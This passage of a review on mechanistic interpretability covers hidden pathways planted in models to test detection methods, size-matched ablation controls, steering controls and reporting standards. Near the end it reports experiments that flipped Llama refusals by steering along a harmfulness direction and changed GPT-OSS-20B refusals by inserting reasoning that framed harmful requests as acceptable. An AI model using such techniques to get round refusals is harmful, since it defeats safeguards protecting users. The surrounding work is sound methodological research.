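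Liu and Chen first tested whether an altered activation's distance from natural ones could identify wrong-mechanism successes. The score was the probability that a wrong-mechanism success lies further from natural data than a genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a related measure based on local patterns of variation scored 0.21 to 0.46 in every model. Wrong-mechanism successes therefore tended to lie closer to natural data than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the model's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

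Reversing the ranking would not give a reliable detector, because on the agreement task both measures were close to 0.5 in the two Pythia models. Neither measure exceeded 0.62 on either task. The measures did better, at 0.53 to 0.84, when Liu and Chen included failed interventions and asked which interventions got most of their margin from a planted pathway. Distance can therefore help find interventions that disturb the network, but it is a poor guide to which successes are genuine.

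*reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score a language model's answers during training, flags a patched activation if its Mahalanobis distance from natural data exceeds 2. Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. If the patch also changes the output by at least 10% of the original difference, the library labels the divergence "pernicious". In Liu and Chen's benchmark, Mahalanobis distance scored anywhere from 0.28 to 0.82 among successful interventions. The threshold of 2 also looks too low. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of natural data equals the number of dimensions, so a typical activation with 768 dimensions lies about 28 from the mean, and the library would flag almost every natural activation.

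### A test further downstream

Liu and Chen's alternative is to check whether the model's decision depends on unusual activity after the intervention. The test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, has four steps:

1. Run the unaltered model on natural prompts. For each possible answer, record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Apply the intervention, and note which answer the model gives and by what margin in logits.
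3. Apply the intervention again, but force every later neuron to stay within its recorded range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer computes from corrected inputs.
4. Divide the margin lost in step 3 by the typical margin on natural prompts.

Suppose an intervention produces "she" with a margin of 5, and the margin falls to 1 when the neurons are kept in range. If a typical natural margin is 4, the score is (5 − 1)/4 = 1, so the unusual activity contributed as much as a typical natural margin. A harmless departure leaves the later neurons unchanged and scores 0.

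The test can't directly detect a pathway in which every neuron stays within its range. One variant therefore replaces each later layer's activation with the closest point on a local approximation of the natural data before applying the ranges. The table shows how well the methods identified interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism, across all models and both tasks.

| Method | Silent, hijack and distributed pathways | In-range pathways |
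|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Downstream test with ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Same, with the added projection | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the first column are partly due to the design, since forcing a silent unit back to zero is almost the same as switching off the pathway. The in-range pathways are a harder test, and on the three larger models the version with ranges alone scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them. The projection raised this to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on the agreement task in Qwen. On the gender task, however, it scored close to chance, with 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2.

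Individual scores are also somewhat unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66, and the score of the version with ranges fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore base their conclusions on averages over many configurations.

Methods that search for an effective direction are especially likely to find a hidden pathway. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models that contained one of the three visible types, the planted pathways supplied most of the margin in 81–100% of its successes on the gender task. When they barred DAS from using the 32 main directions of variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model, it still succeeded on 8–26% of the gender examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence about the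 model's normal mechanism unless the researcher has checked for such pathways.

### What happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show that detection is difficult, but they don't show how often real models have such pathways. Liu and Chen therefore ran the version with ranges on unmodified models and counted the successful interventions that scored above 1. For full patches, mean differences and ordinary DAS, the share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and the Pythia models and zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

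Results for restricted DAS were more mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, Liu and Chen excluded only the original DAS direction and one main direction of variation. The search succeeded on 24–33% of examples, depending on the task, and none of its 2,232 successes scored above 1. This suggests that the genuine signal spans more directions than were excluded, which fits Wu and colleagues' argument about natural variation.

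In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (about 30%) scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on the gender task. All of them came from interventions at the final token and involved ordinarily active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Forcing neurons back into range is also an intervention, and self-repair in later layers could distort the score.

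The low rates elsewhere are evidence only against pathways that are visible in single neurons. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold flagged 80–94% of wrong-mechanism successes of the visible types but at most 2.6% of those of the in-range types. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention or other positions.

### Large steps and small ones

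Large steps are a concern, and Grant and colleagues point to circuit-tracing experiments that multiply features by as much as 15. Their small network shows how step size matters and why even a small step doesn't guarantee activations the network would produce on its own. The next table shows the results of multiplying the difference between the class averages by a coefficient α and adding it to each B activation. "Ordinary" is the combined output of units 1 and 2, and "hidden" is the output of unit 3.

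| α | First B: ordinary | First B: hidden | Second B: ordinary | Second B: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the second B activation, small steps work through an ordinary unit, and the hidden pathway opens only at an α of about 1.33. Researchers usually worry about this pattern. For the first B activation, the hidden pathway opens at about 0.67, before any ordinary unit responds. The smallest step that changes the answer therefore uses only the hidden pathway, so choosing the lowest effective coefficient would select the wrong intervention.

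Liu and Chen's results show both patterns. They used DAS directions learned on unmodified models, so the directions could not have adapted to the planted pathways, and multiplied the swap by factors between 0.2 and 4. On the gender task, the three visible types of pathway supplied most of the margin in 31–77% of the successes. Wrong-mechanism successes were also often closer to natural data than genuine successes were.

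These rates are weak evidence of how often overshoot triggers hidden pathways in ordinary models, because Liu and Chen placed the thresholds just beyond the natural range. In the unmodified models, multiplying the mean difference by up to 5 produced almost no successes that depended on single neurons outside their natural range (at most 0.2%). A large step is a reason to check its downstream effects, but it does not by itself show that the result is wrong.

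### Keeping interventions natural

One remedy is to train the intervention to produce natural activations, which Grant and colleagues do with a counterfactual latent loss. When an intervention should change one variable and preserve another, they average natural activations that already have the intended values of both. The loss penalises DAS for producing activations that differ from this average in position or direction.

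In a 7-billion-parameter model, giving this loss a small weight brought the altered activations closer to natural ones without lowering DAS's success rate. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on the loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007. The resulting directions also worked better on classes left out of training.

The method needs natural examples with the right combination of values, and for the language model, Grant and colleagues had to generate them specially. It also penalises harmless departures along with pernicious ones. An average of natural activations may not be natural either. In Grant and colleagues' three-unit network, the average of the two A activations switches on none of the units, so the network would classify it as B.

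Projection, another of their suggestions, has the same problem. It moves an altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In the three-unit network, this closes the hidden pathway, but it moves both patched activations to the average, where they no longer count as A. Projection therefore also undoes the intervention that had worked through an ordinary unit.

Liu and Chen instead added a term to the DAS objective in GPT-2 that penalises later MLP activations for straying from those of natural runs with the intended answer. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on visible planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. Evidently, DAS could have found interventions that used the model's own mechanism, but without the penalty it found ones that relied on planted pathways.

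The penalty was much less effective when DAS had to avoid the genuine signal. Restricted DAS succeeded less often with the penalty, but 92–100% of its remaining successes on the gender task still relied mainly on visible pathways. A researcher searching in the wrong part of the network could therefore still get a convincing false result. Liu and Chen have tested the penalty only on GPT-2.

A more flexible form of projection uses a model trained on natural activations. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from data, on one billion residual-stream activations from a Llama model. After adding a steering vector to an activation, they mixed the result with an equal share of random noise and used the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. This should keep the steered concept but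 remove combinations of values that natural activations don't have.

This improved steering towards sparse autoencoder features, personality traits and positive sentiment. At the same level of fluency, the text expressed the target concept more strongly. The benefit was greatest when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is where steering often makes text incoherent. Larger diffusion models trained with more computation worked better.

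However, better text is not evidence about how the model normally works, and Luo and colleagues did not test for hidden pathways. Their diffusion model processes one token at a time, so it can't detect when activations at different positions are inconsistent with each other. It also corrects the activation only where the intervention takes place, and Liu and Chen found that a natural-looking activation there does not rule out a hidden pathway later on. Adding more noise lets the diffusion model correct the activation more but preserves less of the original. The correction also changes the size of the intervention, because the final activation no longer differs from the original by exactly αv.

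## Controls that match the size of the intervention

When an ablation lowers a model's accuracy, the drop may come from losing what the component computed or from the disturbance itself. Some points in a network are so sensitive that almost any change there lowers accuracy. To find out how much of the drop comes from the disturbance, a researcher can make an equally large change at the same place with scrambled content and compare the results.

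### Scrambling an ablation

Kousar and Zia (2026) call this control a size-matched null in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers whose later stages contain both attention blocks and Mamba blocks, which carry information across the image in a running state. Their test has four steps:

1. Mean-ablate one block. If its output is x and its average over 256 reference images is x̄, this adds Δ = x̄ − x to the residual stream. Record the loss of accuracy.
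2. Shuffle the channels of Δ, which means putting its numbers in a random order, and add the result to the original output instead. Use the same order for every image and position.
3. Repeat with ten different shuffles and average the losses.
4. Subtract the average null damage from the real damage. The difference is the content effect, C.

For example, shuffling Δ = (3, 0, −4) might give (−4, 3, 0). Both have length 5, but the shuffled vector no longer points in the direction that removes the block's information. A second version flips the sign of each channel at random, which might give (−3, 0, −4). This keeps large numbers in the channels where they normally occur, but it is a weaker control because about half of the channels still change exactly as they do in the real ablation.

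### Results in three image models

Mean-ablating a single block of MambaVision-T, the smallest model in the family, lowered accuracy on the full set of 50,000 ImageNet validation images by 0.08 to 1.13 percentage points, depending on the block. The shuffled versions lowered it by almost the same amount. Averaged over the 12 blocks, C was −0.016 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to +0.016. Kousar and Zia had decided before the full runs to treat anything within ±0.10 points as equivalent to zero.

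This changes the interpretation of the result for the model's first attention block. Ablating that block lowered the score by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, which in a standard analysis would make it the most important. But the shuffled change lowered the score by 1.29 points. The ablation also made the largest change relative to the length of the residual stream, at a place that seems fragile. Ablating the second attention block and ablating one of the Mamba blocks made changes of the same relative size, yet the first lowered the score by 0.58 points and the second by 0.08. Attention blocks always come after Mamba blocks within a stage, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from the effect of position.

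A null is useful only if its effect sometimes differs from the real ablation's, so Kousar and Zia also tested two image transformers without Mamba blocks. Damage in the table is in percentage points.

| Model | Average damage per block | Largest C where the real ablation did more damage | Largest gap where the null did more damage | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
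| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 0.91 |

The last column compares the typical size of C with the typical damage, corrected for noise. It is 0 if the nulls reproduce the damage of every block and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage. On this measure, MambaVision-T is close to Swin-T. MambaVision-T's content effects are small mostly because removing any one block does little damage, so the absolute figures alone would exaggerate the difference between the models.

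Averaging over blocks can also hide content effects. Eight of Swin-T's 12 blocks had a significant C, but some were positive and others negative, so the average was only 0.07 points. An estimate from a single shuffle can also be far off. For Swin-T's first block, one shuffle gave a C of 1.65 points, while the average over ten shuffles was 0.32.

The 8.7-point gap comes from the first layer of DeiT-Small, where the real ablation lowered the score by 1.4 points and the shuffled ablation lowered it by 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels that are normally small, so the shuffled control may be a more unnatural disturbance than the ablation it is supposed to match. A negative C therefore doesn't mean that the block's content was harmful.

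### Why a block with a small content effect may still matter

The real ablation removes information and the null adds noise, so the two can lower accuracy by similar amounts for different reasons. Mean ablation leaves a block's average output in place, so neither accuracy drop reflects what that average contributes.

The information may also be present in several blocks. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T together reduced performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single-block losses. Removing all six Mamba blocks reduced it by 3.9 points, or 3.7 times the sum. Across the three MambaVision models, this ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4. Redundancy and self-repair can produce this pattern, but disturbances that reinforce one another might too.

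Kousar and Zia therefore built nulls for whole groups of blocks. When each attention block had its own shuffle, the group null lowered performance by 4.2 points. But separate shuffles destroy any alignment between the blocks' changes, and aligned changes add up to a larger total. Two changes of length 1 add up to a length of 2 if they point the same way, but only 1.41 if they are at right angles. With one shared shuffle for all the attention blocks in a stage, the drop grew to 7.8 points, still far below 20.6. What the attention blocks compute therefore matters a good deal, although the single-block tests had hardly detected it.

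The evidence from pairs is weaker. For three of the four attention pairs with the strongest interactions, a shared shuffle reproduced nearly all of the extra damage. The exception was the first two attention blocks, where the real ablation did 0.84 points more damage than the shuffle accounted for. These two include the block that looked merely fragile on its own.

Content effects also depend on the images. When Kousar and Zia added noise to the photographs, C for the first Mamba block rose from 0.08 points to 4.07. At a higher image resolution, the average C was 0.23 points when they recomputed the reference means at that resolution, but close to zero when they reused the old ones. A poorly chosen reference distribution can therefore hide a content effect by adding the same irrelevant disturbance to both the ablation and its null.

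### Checking the intervention and the readout

Before comparing an ablation with a null, researchers need to check that their code removes what they think it removes. Ablation code usually relies on a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the forward pass. As described earlier, Huang found code whose hook ran too late, after the attention block had mixed its heads together. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of four words, head scores from the faulty and correct versions had a correlation of 0.057 in GPT-2 small and 0.001 in the smaller DistilGPT2. The faulty version runs without errors and does change the output, so its results look plausible. Huang's code therefore includes tests that the correct hook zeroes only the chosen head's numbers and that removing the hook restores the original output exactly. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level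 Causal Transfer* (2026) adds another useful check, replacing an activation with itself. If the output changes, the patching code is at fault.

The readout also needs room to move. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic questions that Huang used for comparison. An accuracy of zero cannot fall any further, and near 100% it registers only losses severe enough to change an answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the right answer, which averaged −0.83 nats for copying and −7.44 for arithmetic and could change in both tasks. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm.)

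Log-probability can change with the model's confidence even when the ranking of the answers stays the same. In MambaVision-T, real ablations and their nulls often lowered the log-probability of the correct class by different amounts, but lowered its rank by almost the same amount. For the last attention block, the real ablation reduced accuracy more than the null did, but reduced log-probability less.

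### Random heads and held-out data

When a researcher ablates 144 heads and reports the five largest effects, those effects will be large partly by chance. Huang controlled for this by splitting 200 copying examples in half, choosing the top five heads on one half and measuring their effects on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), so the selection depended little on the particular examples.

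Huang then compared the five heads with 1,000 random sets of five. A second comparison used layer-matched sets, which had as many heads in each layer as the selected set but included none of the selected heads. Four of the selected heads were in the first two layers, so without layer matching, the result might only have shown that early layers are sensitive. The figures are averages over heads ablated one at a time.

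| Heads | Average loss of log-probability (nats) | Middle 90% of the random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 0.412 | – |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the random or layer-matched sets reached 0.412, which corresponds to a drop of about a third in the probability of the right word. This is strong evidence that the selected heads affect the copying task more than most heads do.

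The evidence that the selected heads in GPT-2 small are specialised for copying is much weaker. Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The average difference was 0.139 nats for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, but 7.8% of random sets would be expected to do at least as well. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and the share of random sets expected to match it rose to 27.4%. The evidence for specialisation was stronger in DistilGPT2, where the difference was 0.492 nats and no random set matched it. The selected heads in GPT-2 small may therefore be generally important, with no special role in copying.

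These controls match the number of heads and their layers, but not how far each ablation moves the residual stream. Zeroing a head's output moves the stream farther when that output is large, so some selected heads may have scored highly for that reason. Comparing each ablation with a control intervention of the same size would test this. Huang also notes that zero ablation is off-distribution and that the study did not repeat the experiment with mean ablation or resampling.

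The same problem arises when researchers ablate groups of features or channels. *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) ablated 140 channels that responded to visual illusions, which reduced the illusion signal in a later layer by 43.8%. Ablating 500 random sets of 140 channels reduced the signal by only 4.7% on average, with the middle 95% of results ranging from an increase of 21.4% to a reduction of 28.2%. The effect of the selected channels is well outside that range, but ablating the same number of channels does not guarantee an intervention of the same size. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches size directly for sparse autoencoder features. It adds other features to the control group in random order until their combined contribution to the residual stream is about as long as that of the group being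 tested.

### Random vectors for steering

The usual control for steering is a random vector. It has to be as long as the steering vector, because a longer vector generally disturbs the model more. It also has to be added at the same layer and token positions, because the same vector can disturb the model far more in one place than in another. If the steering vector's length varies between tokens, the control's length should vary with it. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) does this by giving its random direction the same magnitude as the real intervention at each position.

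*How Far Can You Steer?* documents such a control well. It steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal. The author chose the layers and coefficients on one set of prompts, fixed them, and measured the effects on another. For each of the 109 resulting settings, the author then tried 20 random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and with the same signed coefficient. The real vectors had a clear effect on average and the random ones almost none.

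Random vectors that push the answer in opposite directions can have an average effect near zero, so the spread of their effects is more informative than the average. In 105 of the 109 settings, the real vector's effect was larger than the 97.5th percentile of its random vectors' effects. With only 20 random vectors, the real vector would have the largest effect by chance 1 time in 21, or 4.8%, so the paper uses the comparison only descriptively.

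With only one random vector, a researcher can't measure how much the effect varies between random vectors. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a language model's stories towards or away from social events and used a single random vector as a control. At the highest strength, this vector alone reduced the measure of social events by 7.8 percentage points. The real vector raised the measure by 33.9 points compared with the random one but by only about 26 compared with no steering, so reporting both comparisons shows how much the baseline matters.

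Sometimes a steering vector does little or no better than random vectors of the same size. *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* (2026) steered models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and, as a control, tried 20 random vectors of the same size at the same layer. In one model, CheXOne, all three selected steering vectors scored within or near the range of the random ones, so a better score was not evidence that those vectors represented the disease.

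### What a vector of equal length fails to match

Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model's output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, measure the disturbance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered and unsteered output distributions on unrelated prompts. For a small coefficient c and a direction v of length 1,

KL ≈ ½c² · vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to movement in each direction. If vᵀFv is four times as large for one direction as for another, equal lengths produce four times the divergence. To match the two, the researcher has to halve the coefficient of the more sensitive direction. When *How Far Can You Steer?* matched its random vectors this way, the real vectors exceeded the 97.5th percentile in 92 of the 109 settings, somewhat fewer than with matched length.

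Luo, Liang and Xuan compared KL-matched random directions with a vector that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a mistaken user. The random directions still produced 26.5% of the vector's effect on average. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, so effects that depend on the sign should roughly cancel in that average. The remaining effect suggests that disturbing this model shifts its answers the same way almost regardless of direction.

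Random vectors also test only a very small range of alternatives, because nearly all of them are almost at right angles to the steering vector. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and a given one is typically about 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small. To test intermediate angles, Luo, Liang and Xuan compared 960 directions, some random and others built from the model's activations, all matched by KL divergence.

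| Average cosine with the steering vector | Effect as a share of the steering vector's |
|---|---|
| −0.88 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 97% |

Directions with a cosine of only 0.30 had almost three-quarters of the effect. A vector that beats random controls may therefore be only loosely aligned with the direction that matters most. The table covers one behaviour at one layer of one model and pools directions built in different ways, so the curve may have a different shape elsewhere.

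Natural activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random vector mostly points where they vary little. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) instead draws random directions with the same pattern of variation as the real activations, which tests whether any typical direction would move the readout. *SteerCheck* restricts one set of random directions to the eight along which activations vary most. These had larger effects than unrestricted directions (95th percentile of 3.84 logits versus 2.35), but none reached the steering vector's 4.23.

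A stricter control rebuilds the steering vector after randomly swapping the positive and negative labels within each pair of examples. This keeps the data and the method and is meant to remove the concept, but it may not do so. Suppose three pairs all differ by exactly the same vector v. After random swaps, the differences sum to ±v or ±3v, and rescaling the sum to the original length gives either v or −v. Half of the controls are then identical to the vector being tested.

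This happens to a lesser degree with real data. In *SteerCheck*, a quarter of the 320 label-swapped vectors had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, so it failed the study's preset 1% threshold. All four had cosines above 0.80 with the real vector. The failure is weak evidence against the steering vector because the vectors with larger effects were close to copies of it. The same problem may explain why the real vectors in *How Far Can You Steer?* exceeded the 97.5th percentile of label-swapped controls in only 79 settings. Luo, Liang and Xuan recommend reporting the cosines alongside the test, which requires no further runs of the model.

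Even a perfectly matched control can't show which concept a vector represents. For each of 64 facts, Luo, Liang and Xuan tested their vector on one prompt in which the user was wrong and another in which the user was right. Across two models with two readouts each, the vector improved the score in all four cases when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of the four when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the models more likely to disagree with the user, whether or not the user was mistaken.

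## What a comparable report should contain

Two papers can report ablating the same attention head but describe very different experiments. One might zero the head's output at every token and report accuracy. The other might replace the output with a mean from matched prompts at the last token only, hold later components at their original outputs, and report a logit difference. If only the second finds a large effect, the papers don't necessarily disagree, but readers can tell only if both state the replacement value, the token positions, how later components were treated, and the metric.

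*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which two peer-reviewed papers gave conflicting explanations of how networks trained on group multiplication, an operation from abstract algebra, compute their answers. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made the two impossible to compare.

### Whether a standard exists

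Interpretability has no general reporting standard yet. Lan and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the field had no widely enforced standard, and in November *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed established reporting practices among the field's needs.

The closest thing to a shared protocol is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB* to compare methods for finding circuits and features. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition that used the benchmark as its common framework at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models.

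For circuits, the benchmark fixes most of the choices about ablation. Each prompt comes with a set counterfactual prompt, and the evaluation replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from that prompt. The score is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every component ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. The benchmark also sets the circuit sizes to test, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and keeps a private test set.

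Researchers may find their circuit with a different kind of ablation from the evaluator's, but this puts them at a disadvantage. When a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients used counterfactual ablation, as the evaluation does, its IOI circuits in GPT-2 small had a distance of 0.03 from the full model's behaviour. The distance was 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.30 with optimal constants, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Mueller and colleagues expected this difference, partly because a search that uses the evaluator's ablation more closely resembles the evaluation. The scores are therefore weak evidence that mean and optimal ablation are worse in general. The circuit evaluation also uses only full replacement, so it produces no dose-response curve, and its random circuits do not control for the size of the disturbance.

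### What the proposals require

In 2026, proposals about reporting came from Lan and colleagues, Kadu and colleagues, Lin and Liu (*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*), Reblitz-Richardson (*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*), and Asiaee (*Certified Interventional Fidelity*).

| Proposal | What researchers would report | What it leaves open |
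|---|---|---|
| Lan and colleagues | Model version, code, prompts, seeds, intervention settings, and results under other metrics and corruptions | How to express the size of an intervention |
| Lin and Liu | Whether the claim is causal, which assumptions it needs, a test of them, and what follows if they fail | The settings of the intervention |
| Kadu and colleagues | The activations reached as well as the readouts, matched intervention ranges, and a four-point test where relevant | The choice of replacement value, and size-matched controls |
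| Reblitz-Richardson | A specification registered before the run, the smallest detectable effect, and the depth of the intervention | The replacement value and the range of strengths |
| Asiaee | The populations of inputs and interventions, a bounded score, and an interval for its average | Whether the score captures the mechanism |

Lan and colleagues want an online platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, and where practices that prove useful become guidelines. They deliberately set no rules themselves. The platform would depend on volunteers, whom they have not yet recruited. In an invented audit, a model flags possible heart attacks from patient descriptions, and a paper claims to have found the components responsible. The auditors confirm the code, the prompts and the effect sizes, then notice that the paper measured only the probability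 of the label "urgent". When the effects are measured by logit difference instead, several of the components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

Lin and Liu want the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add disclosure of assumptions to their submission checklists. For patching, one such assumption is that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway. In an audit of ten papers, they found none with a section on assumptions, although six discussed some of their assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found none, but its coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they would have missed any such section. The proposal therefore rests mostly on the argument that a causal claim has no clear meaning until its assumptions are explicit.

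Under Reblitz-Richardson's five-part specification, researchers match the prompts on how the model responds before any intervention, include a patch that should certainly have an effect, and add a control for specificity. They also state how tokens in the two prompts correspond, and judge the outputs of every condition in the same way. An earlier result from the same research programme showed why the specificity control is needed. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction had flipped 23% of its replies between refusal and compliance. In a later test at matched lengths, that direction flipped none, while the 95th percentile of flip rates for random directions was 61% or 83%, depending on the strength. The original flip rate was therefore not evidence that the direction represented harm. The checklist comes from a single research programme, and the number of errors that programme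 missed is unknown.

Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic formula to results from patching one head at a time and used it to predict the outcome of their four-point test. Its median error was 7.45 logits, whereas predicting zero was off by 0.010. They therefore recommend testing such a formula on joint interventions that were not part of the fit before relying on it to predict joint effects.

### Error bounds that allow repeated checks

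Asiaee's method starts by defining what an average score is an average of. Let Y(X, I) be a score between 0 and 1 for prompt X under intervention I. The quantity of interest is

θ = E[Y(X, I)],  with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π.

D is the population of inputs, and Π is the population of interventions. Π can be a single fixed patch or a rule for drawing patches at random. Making the interventions stronger changes Π and therefore the claim.

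How well a smaller network matches the original can depend heavily on the severity of the interventions used to compare them. Asiaee removed half of the 512 units in one layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits, then tested whether the smaller network still behaved like the original. Each test gave both networks the same intervention, in which every remaining unit had a probability p of taking its value from another image. The two networks agreed in 99.0% of tests at p = 0.1 and in 68.9% at p = 0.5.

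The method then puts an interval around the estimate. For a fixed number of tests n, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the accepted probability of error, say 0.05. This holds only if the researcher chose n in advance. Someone who checks after every batch and stops when the result looks good has many chances to be misled. Asiaee therefore gives each n its own smaller error allowance:

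θ̂ₙ ± √(log(2/δₙ) / (2n)),  where δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

Here θ̂ₙ is the average score after n tests. The allowances for all values of n add up to δ, so there is a 95% probability that all the intervals contain θ, and the researcher can stop at any point. Covering every n widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070 at n = 2,000.

These margins assume that scores vary as much as possible. A method that uses the observed variation gives tighter ones. For each candidate value of θ, it simulates a gambler who bets against that value at odds that would be fair if the value were correct. If the gambler multiplies the starting stake by 20, the method rules the value out at the 95% level. For IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, the method reduced the margin to about 0.005. Showing that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the clean behaviour on average took 102 tests, compared with 1,875 using the formula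 above.

Asiaee also lets researchers focus on interventions that seem likely to fail, and weights the scores so that θ stays the same. Of the three sampling methods compared, ordinary random sampling required the lowest median number of tests, both to confirm high agreement and to rule it out. In another experiment, the median fell from 223 tests to 190 with a small share of targeted interventions, but Asiaee treats the difference as noise because there were only three runs per setting.

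The interval covers error from testing a finite sample, but as Asiaee acknowledges, it does not establish that the score measures the right thing. The recovery score also counts anything above 1 as 1. Miller and colleagues often found circuits that give the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, and this score would make such a circuit look like a perfect match. A narrow interval from thousands of prompts built on a few templates is still weak evidence about prompts worded differently.

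### A minimum set of fields

No single proposal covers all the problems in the earlier sections. Eleven fields would cover the main ones.

| Field | What to state | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Site and hook | Component, layer, token positions and exact point in the code | Ablating a mixture of heads instead of one |
| Replacement and reference data | The inserted value and the prompts it came from | Confusing lost information with misleading information |
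| Size | Distance moved, length of the residual stream there, and a task-based unit such as dose | Ranking a component highly because its ablation was larger |
| Strengths and signs | Results at several strengths in both directions | Treating the result at one strength as general |
| Later components | Whether they recompute or keep their original outputs | Mistaking self-repair for irrelevance |
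| Metric and baseline | The readout and its value without the intervention | Missing effects that the metric can't register |
| Matched controls | The spread of effects from disturbances of the same size | Mistaking a fragile site for an important component |
| Joint interventions | Effects of likely substitutes, alone and together | Mistaking redundancy for irrelevance |
| Unnatural states | Whether the result depends on later activity outside its natural range | Attributing to the model a pathway it doesn't normally use |
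| Selection and test data | How and on which prompts the researchers chose components and strengths | Presenting the luckiest result as typical |
| Claim | Influence, sufficiency, necessity or normal mechanism | Claiming more than the experiment tested |

The site field should include the intervention's depth in the network. Reblitz-Richardson measured whether patching harmful content into a request changed refusals more than patching it out. At layer 16, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 differed by 1.03 on this measure, which suggested that refusal worked differently in the two models, but at layer 12 they differed by only 0.26. Llama's answer was apparently determined before layer 16, so a patch there came too late to reverse it.

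Some studies already report more than one replacement value. Li and Subramani, for example, reported both zero and mean ablation, and said that they computed the means from each task's corrupted prompts.

A comparable report should state the size of each intervention. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) ablated sparse autoencoder features and measured how far each ablation moved the residual stream. The median distance was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth, so raw effects favour common features. Activation size can also distort comparisons between layers. Reblitz-Richardson published a 7- to 15-fold difference between late and early layers in a measure of fragility, but adjusting for the typical size of activations reduced it to about twofold.

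Reblitz-Richardson's experiment on the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B shows the value of testing several strengths, although it changed the model's text instead of its activations. Inserting reasoning that presented a harmful request as acceptable changed none of seven refusals. In a later series that ranged from weak to strong arguments, the strong version changed six of ten. With only seven cases in the first test, the true rate of changed refusals could have been as high as about 43%, so the report should also have stated the smallest effect it could detect.

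For the last field, Huang ranks claims from correlation up to a component's role in the mechanism. Huang places the copying heads in GPT-2 small at the middle level, an intervention effect, because the evidence that they are specific to copying did not hold up in a larger run.

### A worked report

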